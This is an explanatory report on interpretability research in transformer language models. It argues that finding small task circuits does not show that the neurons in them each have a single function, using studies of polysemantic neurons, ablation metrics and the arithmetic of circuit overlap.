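# Why sparse circuits do not imply single-function neurons in language models

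## What are neurons, circuits and the different kinds of sparsity?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In language models, much of this work consists of finding circuits, which are parts of the model that account for its behaviour on one task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". These circuits can be sparse, meaning that a few hundred neurons out of several hundred thousand are enough to reproduce the behaviour. Sparsity does not imply that each of those neurons has a single function, since a neuron in a circuit for verb agreement may also take part in something unrelated on other text. The literature uses "neuron", "circuit" and "sparse" each in more than one sense, so the definitions come first.

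### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer *i*

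r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. At the end the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

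The MLP works in three steps. It multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix, which typically produces a list about four times as long. It applies a nonlinear function σ to each number in that list separately. Then it multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to get back to the original length:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

m = W₂h + b₂

The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. In this report, a neuron is one coordinate of h, the number after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. Its MLPs are gated, which means that h is the elementwise product of SiLU(W_gate x) and W_up x, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A neuron is still one coordinate of h, but its activation can now be strongly negative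 as well as strongly positive.

Multiplying out the last step gives m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + b₂, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the columns of W₂. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, and its activation sets only the vector's scale and sign. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, it adds the same vector for both, so only the rest of the model's activity can distinguish the two cases.

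### Why neurons are a natural basis

The choice of coordinate system for the residual stream is arbitrary. If we rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. We therefore have no more reason to expect coordinate 7 of the residual stream to be meaningful than any other direction in the space.

The nonlinearity in the MLP removes this freedom. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can reorder the neurons of a layer without changing the model, but we cannot mix them. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not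 a single neuron carries it. MLP activations have a privileged basis, but the MLP output m does not, because it goes straight into the residual stream with no further nonlinearity acting on its separate coordinates.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits in Llama 3.1 8B built from the coordinates of h with circuits built from the coordinates of m. The circuits built from h were about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had used the coordinates of m as its baseline, which is probably part of why neurons were thought to yield unmanageably large circuits.

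The theory does not fully describe the residual stream, whose coordinates have some special significance in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm, the Adam optimiser, which normalises each coordinate separately. A privileged basis gives a reason to expect that some neurons align with single features, but it does not guarantee that any particular neuron does. The 2021 work reported that MLP neurons were hard to form hypotheses about, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

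### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's units and their connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. Units can be large, such as a whole attention head, or small, such as one neuron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a task, where researchers average over a dataset of examples. Claims that "this task needs few neurons" are about task circuits.

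Subject–verb agreement is a standard test case. The examples come in pairs: after "The parents" the model should prefer "are", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The score s is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The direct way to learn whether a neuron matters is to change its activation, run the model again and see how far s moves. Doing that for every neuron is slow, so researchers usually rely on attribution, an estimate from gradients:

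attribution of neuron v ≈ (activation on x − activation on x′) × ∂s/∂v

Here x and x′ are the two members of a pair. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and s rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, its attribution is 0.8. One backward pass computes the gradient for all neurons.

The formula assumes that s changes in a straight line as the activation changes, which is rarely quite true. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations; Arora and colleagues used ten. They got better results from a method named RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear ones fixed at their values on the given input, and so needs only one pass. They scored neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each of four versions of the task, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new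 pairs. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results. (The count covers MLP neurons only, and treats one neuron at two token positions as two.)

The alternative to attribution is to learn the circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) attach an on/off switch to every unit and train the switches to keep the model's error on the task low while leaving as few units on as possible. In their models, this found much smaller circuits than attribution did at every error level they tried. Barez and colleagues say the drawback is that the training adds randomness and sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate. A circuit found this way is a small set of units that is sufficient for the task, and there may be other such sets.

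### Testing a circuit

The tests use ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the particular input. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some body of text. Zero ablation is simpler, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a neuron's activation stays near 2 on all text, setting it to 0 removes a constant that later layers may depend on, and the resulting damage reveals little about the task. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which examined attention heads in Llama models, found that faithfulness scores varied more under zero ablation.

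The result of an ablation also depends on the text used to compute the average. Arora and colleagues average over the task dataset, while Gao and colleagues average over the general text they trained the model on. If the average is taken over agreement sentences, the ablation preserves whatever a neuron contributes equally to all of them, so a neuron that matters can look irrelevant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that together define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether one ablates the circuit or everything else. Circuit scores from different studies are comparable only when these choices match.

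Two scores are standard. Write s(M) for the full model's average score on the task, s(C) for the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, s(C̄) for the average with the circuit ablated and the rest intact, and s(∅) for the average with every unit ablated. Then

faithfulness = [s(C) − s(∅)] / [s(M) − s(∅)]

completeness = [s(C̄) − s(∅)] / [s(M) − s(∅)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means the rest of the model is worse at the task without the circuit. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5, a gap of 3.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.9. If the rest of the model alone scores 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.2, so some of the ability lies outside the circuit.

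Either score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If some of the ablated units had been pushing towards the wrong verb, the circuit alone might score 4.7, giving it a faithfulness of 1.2. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), circuits in the small model Pythia-70m had values either much lower or much higher than 1. The verb agreement results are cleaner than usual. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

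Every term in both formulas is an average over the task's own inputs, so neither formula measures what the same neurons do on other text.

### Three kinds of sparsity

| Kind | What there is little of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity, per input | Neurons active on one input | A token activates 150 of a layer's 14,336 neurons |
| Activation sparsity, per neuron | Inputs on which one neuron is active | A neuron is active on 1 token in 500 |
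| Weight sparsity | Nonzero weights | 999 weights in 1,000 are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections |
| Circuit sparsity | Units needed for one task | 200 neurons reproduce the choice between "is" and "are" |

The two forms of activation sparsity have the same average. If every token activates 1% of the neurons, then the average neuron is active on 1% of tokens. Individual neurons can still be far from that average. For example, if one neuron in a layer of four is always active and the other three never are, a quarter of the neurons are active on every input. Smooth activation functions such as SiLU seldom output exactly zero, so counting a neuron as "active" requires a threshold, and the measured sparsity depends on the threshold chosen.

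A model can have one kind of sparsity without the others. Llama 3.1 8B has small circuits for verb agreement although its weights are dense. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, have sparse activations, but Gao and colleagues classify them as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. Sparse activations do not ensure a small circuit. If each agreement sentence activated a different 100 neurons, the circuit for the task could include thousands. A neuron with sparse weights, such as one with just two incoming connections, will still be active on every token if one of those connections carries a large constant.

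A model can have more than one kind of sparsity. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code with only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest cases, and they also limited nonzero activations to 1 in 4. The circuits in their weight-sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss.

### From few neurons to one function

None of these definitions refers to how many uses a neuron has, although it is natural to assume that if a task needs few neurons, each of them does only one thing.

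The inference from sparse circuits to single-function neurons is appealing because each part of a machine with few parts usually has a job one can name. Neurons in small circuits sometimes look like this too. Gao and colleagues found some whose activity matched simple ideas such as "tokens following a single quote". The inference would also be very useful if it held. A list of 200 neurons with a short label for each would explain the task, and the labels would remain valid wherever else those neurons were active, so researchers could work through a model one task at a time without ever revising them.

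If sparse circuits do not imply single-function neurons, the labels given to neurons in a circuit hold only on the text used to produce them. A neuron that responds to, or is used for, two or more unrelated things is usually called polysemantic. Sharing neurons in this way is efficient if models represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition.

Consider an engineer who wants a model to stop giving out some piece of dangerous chemistry, finds a small circuit for it, and sets those neurons to zero. The test questions on chemistry come back clean. But if one of the neurons also helps the model keep track of units in recipes, the edit has broken that too, and no test on chemistry questions will reveal it. (Even a correctly identified mechanism does not automatically give reliable control, as Barez and colleagues caution, so this adds to a difficulty that exists anyway.)

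Monitoring fails differently, by raising false alarms. Suppose a neuron was active only on requests about explosives in a test set, so a developer sets an alarm to go off whenever it is active. If the neuron is also active on questions about baking bread, and users ask those 50 times as often, then 50 of every 51 alarms are about bread.

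## When does a neuron count as having more than one function, and how common is that?

A neuron that is active on requests about explosives and on questions about bread might have two functions, or one that covers both, such as responding to mixtures that give off gas. Deciding between these descriptions requires defining "function" and choosing which text and activations to examine. Researchers have made those choices differently, so their counts of meanings per neuron are hard to compare.

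### Definitions

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it activates for more than one. They note that the distinction depends on what counts as one feature. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances, which allows for concepts that a model uses and people do not. In practice, however, people judge whether two concepts are unrelated, so some neurons that look polysemantic may track a single property that we have no name for.

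The definition by Gurnee and colleagues covers only what activates a neuron. The neuron's effect on the output is a separate question, and at least as important to anyone who wants to edit the model. In the strict sense, a neuron has a single function if one description covers both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output, across everything the model handles.

### Firing and effect

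The fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream can serve more than one purpose, even when the neuron's trigger looks simple. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most tokens that begin with a capital letter, which fits the start of a new sentence. They also raise the probability of a few lowercase tokens, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they help to write web addresses as well.

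Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used the weights alone to compare what neurons read with what they write. A neuron in a gated MLP has two vectors that determine what it reads from the residual stream and one that it writes back. They measured the cosine similarity between these vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) in 12 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of neurons wrote in a direction similar or opposite to one they read, with 0.5 as the cutoff. For the rest, knowing what a neuron reads leaves much of what it writes unknown. Gerstner and Schütze caution that nearly perpendicular vectors can still represent related concepts, so this result does not show that three quarters of neurons write concepts unrelated to those they read.

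Descriptions of when neurons fire have also been poor guides to what the neurons do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by intervening on the neurons they picked out. On most tasks, this had about the same effect as intervening on randomly chosen neurons. This was partly because the descriptions were poor, since choosing neurons by how well their activations correlated with the target pattern worked much better. Even then, the effect came from groups of hundreds of neurons, and changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour on any task.

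One response is to define a unit's meaning by the causal chains it takes part in, from prompt to output, as Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) do in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. Their units come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activations with a few active units from a much larger set. In Pythia-70m, they found more units that mark plural nouns than units that affect the verb. A unit can therefore respond reliably to plurals and still play no part in verb agreement.

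### One context or all contexts

A neuron has a single function within a context if one description fits it on the inputs of a stated task or domain. It has a single function across contexts if the same description fits it on all inputs. The second property implies the first for every context, but a neuron can have a single function within every context tested and still not have one across contexts, because each context may need a different description.

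Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, an older language model from Google, on about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each coordinate of BERT's final sentence vector, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one of the Wikipedia sets described events and opened with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have had a clear interpretation of the coordinate and been confident in it.

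This was typical, as each coordinate had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. When two annotators read the top ten sentences for a coordinate, both found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for ten sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to the geometry of BERT's representations. Sentences from different collections occupy different regions of the space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be alike. The sentences furthest in any direction in one collection are therefore likely to resemble each other and to differ from the furthest ones in another collection.

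The top sentences for random directions through the space shared a pattern about as often (82%) as those for individual coordinates, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a coordinate is a meaningful unit. The result is also limited evidence about neurons in the sense used here, because these coordinates are in the residual stream. There is more reason to expect some alignment with single features in the hidden layer of an MLP.

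Another measurement by Bolukbasi and colleagues comes closer to showing how often a pattern carries over from one collection of sentences to others. They sorted sentences into five bands by the value of a coordinate and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23–30% of coordinate–word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some patterns do hold in all four, but most of those visible in one collection did not.

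### Broad concepts and lists of unrelated ones

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activated on the names of athletes in particular sports. When they computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to the sport in general, including its players. The hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. The athlete label was therefore too narrow for most of these neurons and wrong for the hockey neuron.

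Two statistics compare a neuron with a proposed label. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on the labelled feature, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the neuron. High recall with low precision means that the neuron responds to the feature but also to other things. This fits a neuron with one broader function just as well as it fits a polysemantic neuron. For instance, one neuron in Pythia 6.9B activates on all passive verbs, on prepositions next to them, and on some past participles, but a grammarian might well call these one construction.

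Automating the judgement does not remove this difficulty. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) clustered the image patches that most strongly activated units in an image model. Most units whose patches split into clusters had two or three clusters. A language model judged whether those clusters differed in meaning, so the result depended on that model's concepts.

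A reasonable way to choose is to test which description predicts new cases. If the neuron for bread and explosives responds to mixtures that give off gas, it should also be active on texts about airbags and fizzy drinks. If it isn't, the list is the better description, and the neuron is polysemantic.

### Negative and weak activations

Neurons in a gated MLP can have strongly negative activations, which subtract the neuron's output vector instead of adding it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that activations cluster near zero with long tails on both sides, and that each tail is selective for its own direction in the input. A neuron therefore has two sets of strongly activating texts, which may be unrelated.

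Sometimes one description covers both a neuron's positive and negative activations. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model, that affects the word "when" at points where the model is not already predicting it. Its activation is negative and makes "when" more probable if other words related to time are likely; otherwise it is positive and makes "when" less probable. A neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) is harder to describe in one phrase. Its activation reached +2.76 on code with comparison and negation operators, and was similarly high on text about positive and negative quantities. It was −4.53 on a sentence with the phrase "it wasn't until 1817" and −3.49 on "for many years". Someone who looked only at the highest activations would call it a polarity neuron and miss its response to time expressions, which is larger in magnitude.

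A neuron's function can depend on the strength of its activation as well as the sign. Another OLMo neuron, when strongly active, counteracts whatever signal the residual stream already carries for or against the word "again". On a word such as "once", which "again" could plausibly follow, the neuron has a weak negative activation that makes "again" more likely. This negative activation occurs because the smooth activation function dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs, where ReLU would output zero.

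Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that the different concepts a neuron responds to tend to occupy different ranges of its activation. On news articles, one unit in a Llama model had middling values for stories about microprocessors, higher values where technology stories shaded into business, and lower ones where they touched on sport. Altering the unit only within the range for a target concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking it entirely. (These units are coordinates of hidden-state vectors, like those in the BERT work, and not MLP neurons.)

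Their evidence that the units are polysemantic is weaker. They call a unit polysemantic if it ranks among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But both classes consist of film reviews, so a unit that responds to writing about films would appear on both lists even if that were its only function.

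### Counts of meanings per neuron

The best-known counts are mostly of patterns in the text that activates a neuron most strongly, and it is normal for a neuron to have more than one such pattern. None of these counts gives the share of neurons with several functions in the strict sense.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons at random, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and one graduate student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6.

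The 3.6 patterns were not necessarily unrelated functions, and a single sentence beginning could count towards several. For a neuron that responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", the subject and the word both count as patterns. The method could miss other patterns, because between 20% and 35% of the examples fitted no identified pattern, and a meaning that occurred only once or twice in the 25 examples did not count. The annotators also saw at most one in 400,000 of the average neuron's activations. A typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's neurons, so the average neuron would be active on at least 10 million of the roughly 100 million tokens in the training text.

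The patterns also describe only the inputs that activate a neuron. Geva and colleagues separately checked whether the token that a neuron's output vector most favours matched the actual next token in the neuron's top example. In the lower ten layers they almost never matched, and in higher layers the match rate reached about 3.5%. That is well above chance, but it leaves the effects of most neurons unexplained.

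Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from features to neurons. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict over 100 features of text from the activations of a few neurons, sometimes only one, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For compound terms such as "social security", where the pair means something different from its parts, they found many single neurons that separated the term almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of the same words. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons activated on many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

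The same study also has the best early candidates for neurons with one function. One neuron activated almost only on French text. Another activated on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword. The researchers also tested the effects of such neurons and found that setting one to zero made prediction worse in its own context but barely changed it in others. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

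Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons are monosemantic but say that proving it is extremely difficult. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, which may be an exception, depending on how one defines "French". More seriously, a probe only tests for features that somebody thought to include. If the neuron also responds to something rare, summary statistics will not show it.

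The choice of comparison text can make this much worse. Suppose a neuron is active on 98% of tokens in paper titles and 2% of all other tokens. In a test set that is half titles, its precision is 98%. In ordinary text where one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, its precision is about 5%. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.95 for titles, even though titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so this neuron may have a single function that is broader than its label.

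More recent work has automated the counting. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had GPT-4o describe the texts that strongly activate a neuron and split each description into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm then grouped the similar ones, and the number of groups is the number of meanings. They applied this to four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Average meanings per neuron, by layer |
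|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 |

Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so these averages are not estimates for the whole model. Neurons that are active on more text have more opportunity to show several patterns. The study also again used text with high activations, which leaves out weak activations and probably strongly negative ones.

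The clustering also seems to count some meanings twice. One Llama neuron received three meanings: the word "Rolla", names of towns with notable institutions, and names of towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each description is a special case of the next. Another neuron received six meanings, all related to programming, and three of them involve the "#" symbol or the start of a comment. Most readers would probably say the first neuron has one function and the second has two or three.

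Even when given several descriptions per neuron, a simulator model predicted activations only moderately well, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 for the other two models. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance. The rest could come from meanings the descriptions missed, imprecise wording or simulator errors.

### Why the strongest examples make neurons look simpler

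Researchers usually interpret a neuron by reading the 10 or 20 examples on which it is most active. This method tends to overstate how often neurons have a single function.

Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated things. In a million tokens, the first occurs 1,000 times with an average activation of 6, and the second occurs 100,000 times with an average of 3. Both sets of activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top 20 activations for the first thing are all above about 8. That is five standard deviations above the average for the second, which will almost certainly not reach that level in this sample. A researcher who reads the neuron's top 20 examples will therefore see one consistent pattern, even though the second thing accounts for 99% of the neuron's responses and 98% of its total activation.

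Searching more text does not help if one still looks only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues saw the variety in the neuron that responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven" when they plotted its activations on chosen phrases from 300 million tokens. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". In a larger corpus, the top 20 examples lie further into the tail of the activation distribution, and one narrow pattern is more likely to fill all 20 places.

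A neuron's lower activations, which its top examples don't show, can strongly affect the output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from the top examples and can't be reliably predicted from them. They evaluated their explanations on vision models, so the size of the effect may differ in language models, but the mechanism is the same as in the example above. A small effect on each of 100,000 tokens can easily outweigh a large effect on each of 1,000.

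### The same word with different meanings

The opposite error is to count one function as several. For example, a neuron that activates on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may be responding only to the word, even though it appears to have two unrelated functions. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from this lexical confound.

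They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses from SemCor, a corpus in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. They then paired sentences in four ways, which we can illustrate with "bank":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "window" |

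For each pair they compared the MLP activations at the target word, mainly by cosine similarity. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of the same word with different meanings overlapped more than two different words with the same meaning. To express the size of this gap they divide it by the full range:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

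If the similarity were 0.60 for the same word with the same meaning, 0.50 for the same word with a different meaning, 0.35 for a different word with the same meaning, and 0.30 for a different word with a different meaning, R would be (0.50 − 0.35)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 0.5. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. R averaged 0.45 in Llama 2 70B and stayed above zero at every layer of every model.

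We should expect some of this, because the same token enters the model as the same vector whatever it means. R is already between 0.71 and 0.89 when computed from those input vectors alone. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that R exceeds this baseline in the first MLP layer of models that predict the next token. But for five of the six models compared, the margin is only 0.02 or 0.03, and R falls far below the baseline in later layers. The simplest reading is that the model starts from the word and works out its sense layer by layer, without ever fully discarding the word.

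Ait Hou and Hwa also looked at individual neurons. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer distinguished strongly between two senses of a word. To test whether these neurons affect prediction, they ablated them in GPT-2 and recorded perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on each sense. Ablating the neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on that sense and by 0.10 on the other. The result for the first sense is less convincing, because ablating its neurons raised perplexity on that sense by 0.55, but ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64.

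The confound also affects sparse autoencoders. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the units active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. The share was nearly the same in a GPT-2 autoencoder with four times as many units. Not all of these units can be word detectors. One responded equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding lexical form, but a unit active that often can hardly identify any particular word.

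When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their data, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. That figure applies only to ambiguous words, which the data consist of by design. Correcting the scores for neurons that detect a word reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in the middle of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average over its layers. They regard this as a conservative lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. However, a neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses and also to something unrelated is still polysemantic. Earlier counts are probably somewhat too high because they include word detectors, but these results give little reason to think that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors.

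This confound affects some studies more than others. Geva and colleagues print the full list of examples for one neuron, and nearly all of them end in "press", whether it refers to pushing a button, a news conference or a wrestling move. The annotator recorded two patterns, the word "press" and the subject of news, but three of the four examples labelled as news also end in "press", so one pattern would have been enough. A shared word cannot explain the compound-term neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common.

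Whether a neuron that responds to "bank" in every sense has one function depends on how one wants to use it. "The word *bank*" is a short, accurate description of when it fires in all contexts, but the neuron is of little use to someone who wants to edit a model's facts about finance without changing those about rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights. Edits limited to sense-selective neurons scored 0.540 for selectivity, compared with 0.519 for ordinary edits, a small but statistically significant gain. Edits limited to neurons that respond regardless of sense scored lowest, at 0.512.

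## Why does a small circuit for each task leave room for many functions per neuron?

Researchers find a circuit by starting from a task and looking for the neurons that matter to it. Counting a neuron's meanings requires a different search, for everything that activates that neuron. The result of either search is weak evidence about the other, so a model can have a small circuit for every task and still have neurons with many functions.

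### The order of the quantifiers

The two properties are claims about different things:

- Circuit sparsity: for each task, there is a small set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour.
- Single function: for each neuron, there is one description that fits it on all inputs.

Circuit sparsity limits how many neurons a task uses. It sets no limit on how many tasks use a neuron.

A less obvious version of the same mistake starts from labels. Suppose researchers study many circuits that contain neuron n, and in every one of them the neuron has a single clear role. They have shown that for every task t there is a description d that fits. A single function across contexts requires one description that fits on every task. Using ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is":

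∀t ∃d (d fits n on t) does not imply ∃d ∀t (d fits n on t)

Logicians call this step the quantifier shift fallacy. In an example from a university handout, *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, every class at the university has a teacher, but it does not follow that one teacher teaches every class.

### A table of tasks and neurons

Suppose a model has six neurons and performs 12 tasks, each with a circuit of two neurons. A dot means that the neuron belongs to the task's circuit.

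| Task | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | ● | | | | |
| B | ● | | ● | | | |
| C | ● | | | | ● | |
| D | ● | | | | | ● |
| E | | ● | ● | | | |
| F | | ● | | ● | | |
| G | | ● | | | | ● |
| H | | | ● | ● | | |
| I | | | ● | | ● | |
| J | | | | ● | ● | |
| K | | | | ● | | ● |
| L | | | | | ● | ● |

Every row has two dots and every column has four. Twelve tasks with two neurons each make 24 dots, so the six columns average four dots each, whichever neurons the tasks use. If all 12 tasks used n1 and n2, those two columns would have 12 dots each and the others would have none, but the average would still be four.

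If someone studied only tasks A, I and K, each neuron would appear to belong to one task, because these three circuits share no neurons and together cover all six. The other nine tasks use the same neurons in different pairs. Six neurons can form only three separate pairs, so with more than three tasks, at least one neuron has to belong to two.

### Realistic numbers

With N neurons, T tasks and k neurons per circuit, the average neuron belongs to Tk/N circuits. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, going by the layer sizes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). We can take k to be 200, roughly the size of the verb agreement circuit in that model. We have to assume a value for T, because nobody has counted the tasks a language model performs, and the count would depend on how finely one divides them. If T is 100,000, the average neuron belongs to 20,000,000/458,752 ≈ 44 circuits.

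Suppose two circuits each consist of k = 200 neurons chosen at random from the same N = 458,752. Each neuron in one circuit has a k/N chance of being in the other, so the expected number of shared neurons is k²/N, or about 0.09.

| Number of tasks | Average circuits per neuron (Tk/N) | Average neurons shared by two circuits (k²/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.09 |
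| 100,000 | 44 | 0.09 |

The last column stays the same because k²/N does not depend on T. About 92% of pairs of circuits would share no neuron, however many tasks the model performs. Heavy reuse of neurons is therefore compatible with the near-zero overlap that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports for nearly all pairs of its six tasks. With 100,000 tasks, the agreement circuit would share at least one neuron with more than 8,000 others, but a researcher who picked five of those tasks at random would most likely find no overlap with it. The researcher would have to check an average of N/k ≈ 2,300 tasks to find a particular neuron in one more circuit.

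This arithmetic is an illustration, not an estimate for Llama. Real circuits differ in size and are not random selections of neurons, since related tasks presumably share more neurons than unrelated ones, and a few neurons may belong to most circuits. Smaller circuits do mean less reuse if the number of tasks, T, stays the same. At k = 20,000, each neuron would belong to about 4,400 circuits on average, instead of 44. Circuit sparsity is therefore some evidence that each neuron belongs to fewer circuits, but the average isn't close to one unless T is small.

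### A network built this way

A network can be built so that every circuit is small and every neuron serves several circuits. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows how to pack T small networks, each d neurons wide, into a large network with D neurons per layer, where D is less than Td. Each small-network neuron is copied onto several neurons of the large network. Two neurons from the same small network never share a large-network neuron, and two from different small networks share at most one. The next layer reads a value by averaging over its copies, which dilutes the interference from any one shared neuron. This works only if few of the small networks are active at once.

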